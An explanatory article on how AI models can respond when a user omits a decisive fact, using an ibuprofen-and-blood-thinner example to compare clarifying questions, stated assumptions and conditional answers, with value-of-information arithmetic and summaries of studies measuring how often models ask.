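# How AI Models Should Answer When the User Has Left Out a Decisive Fact

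## Missing facts and the ways a model can respond to them

People usually ask AI models such as ChatGPT questions in a sentence or two, and the right answer often depends on something they leave out, such as their age, the country they live in or the medicines they take. A decisive fact is a fact about the user or their situation that would change which answer is right. A request is underspecified if it leaves out at least one decisive fact. A model can respond to an underspecified request by asking a clarifying question, saying what it is assuming, giving a separate answer for each possibility, or guessing without telling the user.

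People normally leave things out in conversation. In *Who won the last elections?*, a thesis on underspecified questions, Huang (2025) attributes this to efficiency, since spelling out every detail takes effort and two people who share a setting and a background can skip most of it. A language model shares little of that background. Patients also do not always know which details are important, as *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health conversations with chatbots, points out. Someone asking about ibuprofen may not mention their other tablets because they don't know that ibuprofen mixes badly with them, and if they did know, they probably wouldn't need to ask.

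### One question and five replies

Suppose a user asks "Can I take ibuprofen for my headache?" without saying whether they take a blood thinner (a medicine that helps to prevent clots). For most people the answer is yes, since "Most adults can use ibuprofen", according to *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, a page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). But for people taking the blood thinner apixaban, the NHS page *Cautions with other medicines* rules out ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed to it, and allows paracetamol.

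Taking ibuprofen with blood thinners poses a real but modest danger to any one person. *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025) followed 51,794 Danish patients who started blood thinners after a clot in a vein. Hospitals diagnosed 3.5 bleeds per 100 patient-years when patients were not taking ibuprofen or related painkillers and 6.3 when they were, or one extra bleed for every 36 patients treated with the painkillers for a year. For ibuprofen alone, the adjusted bleeding rate was 1.79 times the rate without painkillers. These figures describe periods of use rather than a single tablet for a headache, so wrongly telling users that they can take ibuprofen probably harms few of them, but those few seriously.

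Here are five replies a model might give.

- A direct answer resting on a silent assumption: "Yes. Take one or two 200 mg tablets with food, up to three times a day."
- An answer with a stated assumption: "Yes, one or two 200 mg tablets with food, up to three times a day. I'm assuming you don't take a blood thinner."
- A conditional answer: "If you don't take a blood thinner, yes, one or two 200 mg tablets with food. If you do take one, such as warfarin or apixaban, don't take ibuprofen unless your doctor has agreed to it, and ask about paracetamol instead."
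- One clarifying question: "Do you take a blood thinner, such as warfarin or apixaban?"
- A long list of questions: "Do you take a blood thinner? What other medicines do you take? Have you ever had a stomach ulcer? Do you have asthma? Any heart, liver or kidney trouble? Have you had a stroke? Could you be pregnant? Have you ever reacted badly to aspirin?"

An answer that states its assumption gives the same medical advice as one that makes the assumption silently, but adds one sentence. That sentence is the only protection for the user on apixaban, and it works only if they read it, see that the assumption is false in their case and act on it. A conditional answer also depends on careful reading, since the user has to find the branch that applies to them. Both therefore depend on the reading rate, which is the share of users affected by a condition or an assumption who notice it and act on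 it. A clarifying question depends less on careful reading because the model gives no advice until the user responds. It can still fail if the user gives up or doesn't know that the tablets in the cupboard are a blood thinner.

Some silent assumptions are easier to notice than others. In Huang's example, a user asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, "When did we become a unified country?" and got an answer about the United States. An Italian would see the mistake at once. But the ibuprofen answer never mentions blood thinners, so a user who takes one gets no sign that the model assumed otherwise.

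Every item on the long list has a source, even if the list can seem like bad manners. The NHS page on ibuprofen has eight entries for people the drug may not suit, from stomach ulcers to pregnancy, and the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* for ibuprofen adds seven groups of medicines to mention to a doctor first. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to describe the difficulty. They measure how underspecified a problem is by the size of the smallest set of facts that is certain to settle the answer, whatever those facts turn out to be. A particular case can need fewer facts. In their example, the user is thinking of an animal that swims, which could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If the first question reveals that it has gills, it must be the shark, but identifying some of the others takes up to three questions.

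The ibuprofen question has the same asymmetry. A single answer ("I'm on apixaban") is enough for a no, but a safe yes requires the user to rule out every exception on the list. A model that asks about blood thinners, hears that there are none and says yes has still made unstated assumptions about ulcers, kidneys and pregnancy. A sensible reply will often ask about the most likely or most serious exception and cover the rest with a stated assumption or a condition. How many exceptions to ask about depends on how common each one is, how much harm it does and how much the questions annoy people. Decision theory can be used to calculate this number.

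### The response types in the research

Studies that count these replies need labels for them. A much-used set comes from Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, who work with five response strategies:

| Label | What the reply contains | Ibuprofen example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | An open or implied refusal to answer | "I can't give medical advice." |
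| Direct response | One answer, no questions, no branching | The silent assumption, and most likely the stated one |
| Hedge | Many answers, each conditioned on an uncertain factor | The conditional answer |
| Clarify | Up to three questions | The question about blood thinners |
| Interrogate | More than three questions | The long list |

Herlihy and colleagues use "hedge" chiefly to mean a conditional answer, which can be definite for each case it covers, whereas in everyday use the word means vague or evasive wording. Their instructions to the labelling model also count replies that lay out conflicting viewpoints without taking a stance, so a high count of hedges can include some replies that are evasive in the everyday sense.

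A larger weakness, for anyone who wants to know whether users are protected, is that the scheme has no label for stated assumptions. An answer that ends "I'm assuming you don't take a blood thinner" asks nothing and offers one course of action, so it fits best under direct response, the same label as an answer that gives no warning. A reply that gives provisional advice and then asks a question doesn't clearly fit any label either. Herlihy and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the replies and checked it against 280 that people had labelled by hand. GPT-4 matched the human labels on 81% of these, but found only 65% of the hedges. The researchers later used the scheme to compare asking with hedging in film recommendations.

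The labels also describe only the text of a reply, and the same text can have different causes. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. They looked separately at whether an agent detected that a query lacked something and what it did next. The agents often missed the gap, and when they detected it, they often went ahead without asking. Both failures can leave the user with the same unstated assumption, but they probably need different fixes, with better detection for the first and a change in what the model does after detection for the second.

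### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

A model can fail to answer a short question well for at least three reasons. The wording may have two meanings, as in "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?", which could refer to a football team or a baseball team. The model may lack general knowledge, such as a drug interaction that researchers reported last month. Or the answer may depend on a fact that only the user knows, even though the wording is clear and the model has the general knowledge it needs.

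Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues draw this distinction for medicine in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), using a nearly identical example, "What should I take for a headache?". The question is easy to understand, but the answer has to change if the patient is pregnant, has liver disease or takes an anticoagulant. Better training and web search help with missing general knowledge, because the model can learn or retrieve it from existing text, but no medical text records whether this user takes an anticoagulant.

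Suppose two people type the ibuprofen question word for word, and one of them takes apixaban. The model receives the same input from both, so a plain yes endangers one and a plain no denies the other a painkiller they could have used. More training data or searching can improve the model's guess, for instance by showing how many people who ask this take blood thinners, but it cannot reveal which of the two users does. The model can find out by asking a clarifying question. It can also give a conditional answer, which is right for both users as long as each reads the part that applies to them. If the model instead answers on the stated assumption that the user takes no blood thinners, the apixaban user can tell that the advice doesn't apply to them but gets none that does.

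*QuestBench* (2025), a set of reasoning problems with one piece of information removed, treats answering as two steps. The model first turns the words into variables and constraints, and then solves for the quantity that the user wants. Ambiguity arises in the first step, when the words fit several different problems. Underspecification arises in the second step, when the model has identified a single problem but lacks a value needed to solve it. For example, if Janet had *x*₀ eggs and ate one, the number left is *y* = *x*₀ − 1, which the model can't calculate without knowing *x*₀.

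Abbasian and colleagues also tested whether rewording the question can make up for the missing fact. They hid about half of the symptoms in 1,034 synthetic patient cases and tried five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models put the exact diagnosis first in 0.6% to 11.0% of cases, whether they answered directly or rephrased the question first. When a separate program first asked for the hidden symptoms, the range was 57.7% to 71.1%. The size of this increase is weak evidence about real patients, because a simulated user answered the questions from the complete record, and because always guessing viral sinusitis would have scored 29%. The comparison between rephrasing and asking is more informative, since rephrasing adds no information and left the models in the same low range as answering directly.

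A missing fact is also harder to notice than a double meaning. "The Giants" is visibly ambiguous, but nothing in the ibuprofen question hints at a blood thinner. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports evidence of this from agents that carry out tasks. When the instructions stated a constraint ambiguously, some runs stalled. When the instructions omitted the constraint, the agents completed 5.2 percentage points more tasks than with the ambiguous version and slightly more than with full instructions, but all of those completed runs broke the constraint.

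Most missing facts aren't decisive, and people are right to leave them out. *LHAW* (2026), another set of tasks for agents, uses a practical method to find those that are. It removes a piece of information, runs the agents several times, and calls the information outcome-critical if they consistently fail without it. This is close to an experimental test for a decisive fact, but it requires a task with a checkable result, which a question about a headache doesn't have.

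### How common the problem is

In an early count, Herlihy and colleagues had GPT-4 label 600 English queries drawn at random from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 marked 142 of them (more than 23%) as critically underspecified, meaning that an important factor was missing and a good answer was difficult without it. (Their conclusion rounds this up to "over 25%".) One of the 142 asked for places to park near 72nd St without naming the city.

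That figure deserves less trust than its later citations suggest. Herlihy and colleagues also tested the labeller on synthetic queries whose correct labels they knew, and it flagged only 13.9% of the critically underspecified ones. At that rate, it would have flagged about 83 of the 600 real queries even if all of them had been critically underspecified. It flagged 142, so it must have behaved differently on real queries, and its accuracy on them is unknown.

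More recently, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o label 500 questions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and it labelled more than 75% as underspecified. This is not evidence of a rise from 23%, because Kirsten and colleagues kept only questions of 15 to 100 characters, which leave little room for background, and their label covers any query that "lacks the detail required to give a concrete answer". Their examples include "Why do people lie?", which no fact about the user would settle.

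Even widely used question-answering benchmarks contain underspecified questions. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) ran a classifier over four of them, and it flagged from 15.9% of the sampled questions in TriviaQA to 53.4% in FRAMES. The classifier was right on 77% of their expert-checked examples, so these percentages are approximate. Many of the gaps concern an unclear reference or time frame rather than the person asking.

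Wen and colleagues studied what people add when they reword a query. Over two weeks they logged the conversations of three junior researchers with a research agent, and picked out 203 cases in which the researcher had reworded the query after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final wording contained information missing from the first. The most common addition was the scope of the question, followed by technical terms and then preferences about the answer. Because the sample includes only reworded queries, it can't be used to estimate how often users leave out information. It does show that these users could supply the missing information once a poor answer had prompted them.

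The closest available count of missing decisive facts comes from health. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected full ChatGPT histories from 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the safety of the replies in 5,657 health conversations twice, first from the conversation alone and then with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier ones. In all four countries, about one in four conversations first rated low-risk were rated high-risk once the profile was added. Only 5.6% to 9.9% of those first rated high-risk changed to low-risk. The one-in-four figure could be too high, because seeing a list of someone's illnesses may make the model more likely to rate a reply as risky, and because the ratings measure risk rather than injury. It could also be too low, because the profile includes only facts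 that the user had typed at some point.

This last finding complicates the idea that only the user holds the missing fact. In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually disclosed the ulcer or the surgery already, in the same conversation or an earlier one. A model with access to that history can use it without asking again. If the user has never mentioned apixaban to any chatbot, the model still has to ask about it or state the condition in its answer.

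## When asking is worth more than assuming or branching

A clarifying question delays the answer and takes effort from the user, so it is worth asking only if the reply improves the advice enough to justify both. Decision theory measures this improvement with the value of information, which is how much better the expected outcome becomes if the decision maker learns a fact before acting. It equals the average result when the decision maker learns the fact and then chooses the best action for each possible answer, minus the average result of the best action on current knowledge.

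*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to papers from 1956 and 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to a model that is deciding whether to put a question *q* to a user:

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(*θ*) *U*(*θ*, *a*)

VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *q*) *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*)

Here *θ* is the truth about the user (on a blood thinner or not), *b*(*θ*) is the probability the model gives it, *a* is an action such as saying yes, and *U*(*θ*, *a*) is how good that action is for that user. The first line gives the value of answering now. For each possible reply *y*, the second line updates the probabilities to *b*ᵧ and calculates the value of answering then, and it averages these values across the replies. The model asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and answers once no question is worth that burden.

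*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that asking can't help if the reply wouldn't change what the model does. This rules out asking about some facts that sound important. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sweet maker whose records contain old prices for two ingredients. The best possible profit today is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if glucose syrup still had its old price, and $5,110 if maltose did. Both price changes reduce profit, but only the maltose price changes the best recipe, so a planner gains nothing by asking about glucose.

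Language models are poor at telling which missing facts would change their answer. Tang, Fan and colleagues built 43 planning tasks in which a person holds facts that the model lacks. The three models that regularly asked questions, including GPT-6.1 Sol, uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't.

### The ibuprofen question in numbers

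Suppose that one in ten people who ask "Can I take ibuprofen for my headache?" takes a blood thinner. All the numbers in this example are invented. Answering yes is worth 10 to a user who can safely take ibuprofen and −100 to a user on a blood thinner. The −100 is an average, since most people who got the wrong advice would come to no harm. Answering "Take paracetamol instead" is worth 4 to anyone, and asking a question that the user never answers is worth 0.

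Saying yes to everyone is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. Recommending paracetamol to everyone is worth 4, so it is the better choice for a model that can't find out more. If the model knew which users take a blood thinner, it could recommend paracetamol to them and say yes to the rest, which is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4. The value of information is therefore 9.4 − 4 = 5.4.

All of this 5.4 comes from users who can safely take ibuprofen and now get it instead of paracetamol. Users on blood thinners gain nothing, because giving everyone paracetamol would also have kept them safe. But a model that would otherwise have said yes to ibuprofen for everyone gains 10.4 by learning the fact, nearly all of it from avoiding harm. So how much a question protects people depends on what the model would have done without asking.

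In practice, asking is worth less than 9.4 because some people never reply and the extra turn is a nuisance. If *a* is the share who never reply and *c* is the value lost to the extra turn, asking is worth 9.4(1 − *a*) − *c*.

A conditional answer ("If you don't take a blood thinner, yes. If you do, take paracetamol instead") loses nobody in this way, but it depends on the reading rate *r*. The safe users take ibuprofen whether or not they read the condition, which contributes 9. Among the users on blood thinners, a share *r* follow the condition and get 4, and the rest take ibuprofen and get −100. If *k* is the cost of reading the longer text, the total is

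9 + 0.1 × (4*r* − 100(1 − *r*)) − *k* = 10.4*r* − 1 − *k*.

Suppose that a fifth of users never reply (*a* = 0.2), the extra turn lowers the value of asking by 0.5, and the longer text lowers the value of the conditional answer by 0.2. Asking is then worth 7.02. The conditional answer beats it only if *r* is above about 0.79, and if *r* is below 0.5, the conditional answer is worth less than recommending paracetamol to everyone. If everyone reads the condition, the conditional answer is worth 9.2 and asking is clearly worse.

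A stated assumption does almost as well as a conditional answer. It gives users on blood thinners no alternative to ibuprofen, so those who notice it get 0 rather than 4. The total becomes 10*r* − 1 − *k*, at most 0.4 lower for the same length of text. In this example, how many of the affected users read the condition or assumption matters much more than which of the two the model writes.

### Changing the harm and the cost of asking

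The next table varies the harm of a wrong yes and keeps everything else the same.

| Value of a wrong yes | Yes to everyone | Paracetamol for everyone | One question | Reading rate needed for a conditional answer to beat the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 8 | 4 | 7.02 | Any |
| −50 | 4 | 4 | 7.02 | 0.60 |
| −100 | −1 | 4 | 7.02 | 0.79 |
| −1,000 | −91 | 4 | 7.02 | 0.98 |

When the harm is small, the model does best to say yes without asking, or to add a condition if at least about one in seven affected users will read it. As the harm grows, a conditional answer is the best choice only if nearly all of them will read the condition.

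Asking has the same value in every row because the calculation assumes that users answer correctly. Some won't, for example because they don't know that their tablets are a blood thinner. Suppose one in ten users on blood thinners wrongly says they don't take them. The value of asking then falls to about 6.2 if a wrong yes is worth −100, and to −1.0 if it is worth −1,000, well below the value of recommending paracetamol to everyone. So if a mistake would be catastrophic and users may not know the answer, the model should give the safe advice even to those who say they don't take blood thinners.

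If the penalty for the extra turn rises from 0.5 to 2, the value of asking falls to 5.52, and the share of users who must read a conditional answer for it to match asking falls to 0.65. With the original penalty, if more than about 52% of users don't reply, recommending paracetamol to everyone is better than asking.

That last result assumes an unanswered question is worth nothing, but a model can include some advice with the question. It could write "Paracetamol is fine for now. Do you take a blood thinner? If not, you can have ibuprofen." Users who never reply then have advice worth 4. If the longer message reduces the value by another 0.2 and people reply as often as before, this is worth 7.62, compared with 7.02 for the bare question. People might reply less often once they have something to take, which would reduce the gain.

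The table also shows why a model shouldn't decide by confidence alone. In every row the model is 90% sure that the user is safe, yet saying yes is the best of the first three replies at −10 and the worst at −100. *Proactive Service Agents* makes the general point that a fixed probability threshold isn't guaranteed to be optimal when the stakes vary. Dong and colleagues tested this with two guessing games, one about animals, where a correct answer earned 1 point, and one about diagnoses, where it earned 10. With the same penalty per question in both games, their agent kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after a method based on a confidence threshold had stopped.

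### Several missing facts at once

Five yes-or-no facts can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. If each combination calls for different advice, a full conditional answer needs 32 branches, which is more than most people will read in a chat window. The model can instead state five assumptions in a few lines, but then its advice covers only one of the 32 combinations. Users in any other situation learn only that the advice may not apply to them.

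As the number of possible solutions grows, the number of questions needed to identify the right one grows more slowly than the number of branches needed to cover them all. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, show that if all the remaining solutions are equally likely, the most informative yes-or-no question splits them into two equal halves. Five such questions reduce 32 possibilities to one. In their method, the model generates a sample of possible solutions and a sample of possible questions, works out which answer to each question would fit each solution, and asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly.

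Asking questions in a well-chosen order can reduce the number needed, because one answer may make other questions unnecessary. Kobalczyk and colleagues use the request "Write a function to search for an item in a list." The model could ask whether the function should return the item's position or just true or false, what to do if the item appears twice, and what to do if it is missing. If the user only wants true or false, the model doesn't need to ask the other two questions.

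In the ibuprofen question, five possible exceptions still give 32 combinations but only two pieces of advice, since any one exception is enough for a no. A conditional answer needs two branches ("If any of these applies to you ..."), and a single question can cover the whole list. Asking about the exceptions one at a time is much worse, because users with none of them have to answer all five questions. If a fifth of the remaining users gave up at each question, only 33% would reach the end.

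Kobalczyk and colleagues assume that the user can always answer and does so truthfully, and they leave "I don't know" out of the model as noise. They also measure how much information an answer gives, but an informative answer can be useless for the user's decision. "Were you born between January and June?" divides users almost evenly, so it yields nearly one bit, the most that a yes-or-no question can. "Do you take a blood thinner?" yields only 0.47 bits if one user in ten does, but it helps someone decide whether to take ibuprofen, and the question about birth month doesn't.

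People seem to choose between listing and asking in a similar way. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 participants choose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" The menu had two categories with either two or four drinks in each, and the customer was either equally likely to want each category or almost certain to want one. When it was unclear which category the customer wanted, participants tended to list everything if the menu was short and ask a question if it was long.

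In a second experiment, 118 participants rated how likely they were to ask before carrying out an instruction. Ratings were about 20 points higher out of 100 when there were two possible cabinets to open instead of one, but a third cabinet did not raise them further. Ratings also rose, though by less, when a mistake would do more damage, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. In both experiments participants chose among written options, so asking took them no longer than guessing.

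### An agent that estimates the value of its own questions

A model in a real conversation doesn't have a list of probabilities and values, so it has to estimate them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) presents an agent called REVOIR that does this with repeated calls to a language model, and includes a version for answering questions.

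1. The model writes five guesses about what the user means and scores each for how well it fits the conversation. The scores become probabilities.
2. It drafts an answer and rates how well that answer would serve the user under each guess. The average rating, minus any cost, is the value of answering now.
3. It drafts five clarifying questions. For each question and each guess, it imagines the user's reply, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates that.
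4. It asks the best question if the expected rating afterwards, minus the cost of the exchange, is higher than the value of answering now. Otherwise it answers.

REVOIR can also account for the possibility that the user will correct a bad answer. It then adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of answering now, which makes asking first less worthwhile.

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. A simulated user knew the intended meaning of each question, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answering directly scored 0.495. REVOIR scored 0.537 after an average of 1.9 questions. ReAct, a standard prompting method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, scored 0.541 after an average of 3.8. On this model, then, REVOIR asked half as many questions as ReAct, but its answers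 were no better. With GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave more accurate answers than ReAct, which asked few questions and generally asked fewer as its reasoning effort increased.

A variant that chose questions by how much information they would yield, regardless of whether they improved the answer, asked up to nine questions with Llama-3.1-8B and never reached a score of 0.54. This supports distinguishing between how much information a question yields and how much that information improves the answer, although all these scores are close together.

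In the second test, ADAPT, the agent prepared meals in a text-based kitchen for a simulated user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions asked about five times as many as REVOIR but satisfied 44% of the preferences. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked.

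In one result that went against the agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly with some reasoning, beat every method that asked questions. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. The scoring favoured this conditional answer because the judge read every line and took nothing off for length. In the ibuprofen example, this would mean a reading rate of 1 and a penalty of 0 for the longer text, and a conditional answer should win under those conditions.

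The test also favored asking questions. REVOIR does not penalize messages within a word limit (in the main runs, 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user), and the simulated user always replied. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried an inattentive user who answered a fifth of the questions with remarks like "Just go with your best guess." When the first answer was final, REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers with both of the models they tried. But this user never left the conversation, as a real one might.

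The assumption that users can correct wrong answers is harder to accept for health questions. When the simulated user could do so, REVOIR with its largest word limit asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6, received 1.3 corrections and gave slightly better answers. With its smallest limit, questions and corrections together rose from 1.9 to 2.2. Unlike the simulated user, someone on apixaban who gets a plain yes can't tell that the answer is wrong, and may take the tablets before finding out.

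Even when people know something is wrong, they may not say what it is. Tang, Fan and colleagues had 19 people work with a planning agent over 79 sessions. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would fix it. An ordinary simulated user did this in 7% of replies. An agent that relies on corrections will therefore look better when tested with a simulated user than with a person.

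The agent's estimates can be wrong too. Dong and colleagues' agent matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and cost. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing games, at a high cost of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities would on average do no worse than one that never asks, so this one probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' stated probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals, which is a concern because the stakes are highest in medicine.

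A benchmark can ignore the stakes of a wrong answer. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole conversation, giving 1 point for identifying the user's meaning and 0 for missing it, then subtracting a cost for every token the model writes and penalties for unhelpful questions. Regret is the amount by which this total falls short of a reference strategy's. This measure catches models that ask too much or stop too early. But every wrong answer loses the same one point, so a model could score well and still ask too seldom about medicines.

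### When the model has only one answer to give

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a model needs to ask a question depends on the model as well as the request. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows both answers can use the user's reply to choose between them, but a model that knows only about the 2016 film will say Scarlett Johansson or nothing, whatever the user replies.

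World ambiguity is the number of correct answers that a question allows, and model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model can give. Two readings with the same answer count as one. The answer to the ibuprofen question is the same whether the user takes warfarin or apixaban, so the model should ask whether they take a blood thinner but needn't ask which one. The model should therefore abstain if it can give no correct answer, answer if it can give one, and ask if it can give two or more.

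To apply the rule, a program must find out which answers the model can give. The researchers' method, CircleClar, repeatedly asks the model to list every plausible answer. For each one, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer fits, for instance by adding "in the 1967 animated film". CircleClar then asks the rewritten question several times and keeps the answer if the model gives it consistently. Across four models and three sets of questions, CircleClar was the best method for recovering the right set of answers in seven of the 12 combinations. It was also the best at deciding whether to answer, ask or abstain in most comparisons. Simply describing the rule to the models helped little.

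These comparisons test how well CircleClar follows the rule, because the researchers used the same rule to define the correct decision. They don't test whether the rule is good for users, and in one case it clearly isn't. Under the rule, a model that knows only the 2016 film should answer "Scarlett Johansson", which gives someone thinking of the 1967 film a wrong answer with no warning. "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson" would add only a few words and let them notice the mismatch. CircleClar can't prompt the model to add those words if the model has never heard of the other film, but models often know that another version exists without knowing who was in it. Tang, Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out such readings.

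The rule also ignores how likely each reading is and how much a mistake would matter. A model following it asks whenever two readings lead to different answers, even if 999 users in 1,000 mean the same thing and the other would be only mildly annoyed by a wrong answer. The rule also assumes that users have one meaning in mind and will supply it when asked, without any time or effort. It works best as a first filter. If the model would give the same answer under every reading, asking is useless because no reply can change that answer. If the answers differ, the model still has to weigh the likely benefit of asking against the burden on the user.

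### Guessing from the majority

Maximising the average result can leave the same people badly served every time. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, a paper for the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), study this with a simple mathematical model. Each user has *n* yes-or-no preferences about a task, such as a holiday plan. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each preference has a probability *p* of departing from the group's usual taste. The AI model asks about *k* of the preferences and guesses the rest. If it guesses *B* of them wrongly, the user's benefit is

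*U* = *n* − *k* − *B*.

Each question therefore costs as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose that 90% of users belong to the larger group and everyone shares their group's tastes (*p* = 0), so one question identifies the group. With three preferences, guessing the majority's tastes gives the majority a benefit of 3 and the minority 0, an average of 2.7. Asking one question gives everyone 2, because the question subtracts 1, so guessing is better on average. With 30 preferences, guessing averages 27 and asking one question gives everyone 29, so asking is better. Park and colleagues prove that for some values of *n*, asking nothing is best on average whatever the value of *p*, and they conclude that minority users are then systematically under-served.

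They next replace the plain average with a measure that gives extra weight to users who do badly, set by a parameter *γ*. At *γ* = 0 the measure is the plain average, and as *γ* grows it comes to depend only on the worst-off users. In their model, the best number of questions can rise at first as *γ* grows and then fall to zero, because the questions are themselves a burden. Asking about everything would treat all users equally but leave each of them with a benefit of 0.

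The pattern is simpler when questions are less burdensome. Park and colleagues used a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and treated each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the best average result. The best number rose to nine at *γ* = 5 and to all ten at *γ* = 10. The fairness case for asking more questions therefore depends on those questions placing little burden on the people who answer them.

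The ibuprofen example contains the same conflict. When a wrong yes scores only −10, saying yes to everyone averages 8 and asking averages 7.02, so a model that maximises the average won't ask. Asking would lower the expected result for each safe user from 10 to 7.5 and raise it for each user on a blood thinner from −10 to 2.7. The convenience to safe users outweighs the harm to users on blood thinners only because there are nine times as many safe users.

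Park and colleagues assume that users always answer, know their own preferences and find every question equally tiresome, and that the AI model has exact figures for how common each kind of user is. They acknowledge that the effort of answering varies between people. For questions about medicines, that effort is probably greatest for the patients the questions are meant to protect, since someone who takes eight drugs has more to look up and type than someone who takes none.

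## How often models ask when tested on incomplete requests

To test whether a model asks for missing facts, researchers usually take a complete request and delete part of it, so that they know what is missing. For example, a researcher could delete the first sentence of "I take apixaban. Can I take ibuprofen for my headache?" and record whether the model asks a question, answers or declines. Because the tests involve thousands of replies, a second language model, called a judge, usually labels them. Some tests then continue the conversation with a simulated user, a language model that is given the deleted facts and reveals them when asked.

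A fair test also needs complete requests, because a model that always asked would score perfectly on the incomplete ones. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a way to train agents to ask, compares several methods on both kinds. Methods that asked about incomplete requests at similar rates could still differ substantially in how often they made the right choice overall.

### Judging ambiguity and asking about it

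*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how models answer ambiguous questions with how they judge them. The study used 1,000 factual questions drawn at random from AmbigQA, a public dataset. AmbigQA's annotators had found one meaning in 425 of these questions and several in the other 575. For instance, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has different answers in the United States and Britain. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, all from 2025 or earlier, first answered the questions and then, in a separate task, judged whether each one was ambiguous.

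Nine of the ten models labeled more than half of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. But when given the same questions to answer, none asked for clarification more than 4.9% of the time, and seven answered more than 95% of them. The models almost never refused. The table shows the results for six of the models, in percent.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Clear questions it asked about |
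|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Su and Cardie conclude that the models detect ambiguity but don't show it, though the evidence that they detect it is much weaker than the evidence that they don't show it. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as it did ambiguous ones. Each model's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of question, was between 51% and 62%, and random guessing would give 50%. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about half of the users whose questions were clear. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked more often than any other model, but slightly more often about clear questions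 than about ambiguous ones.

Su and Cardie then repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question, much as a chatbot might search the web before replying. The passages raised average accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%. They also made eight of the ten models ask less, and none asked more. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous without the passages, but only 62% with them. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question can be answered. If so, searching could make things worse for the user on apixaban, because a search for ibuprofen and headaches will easily find a page that seems to answer the question.

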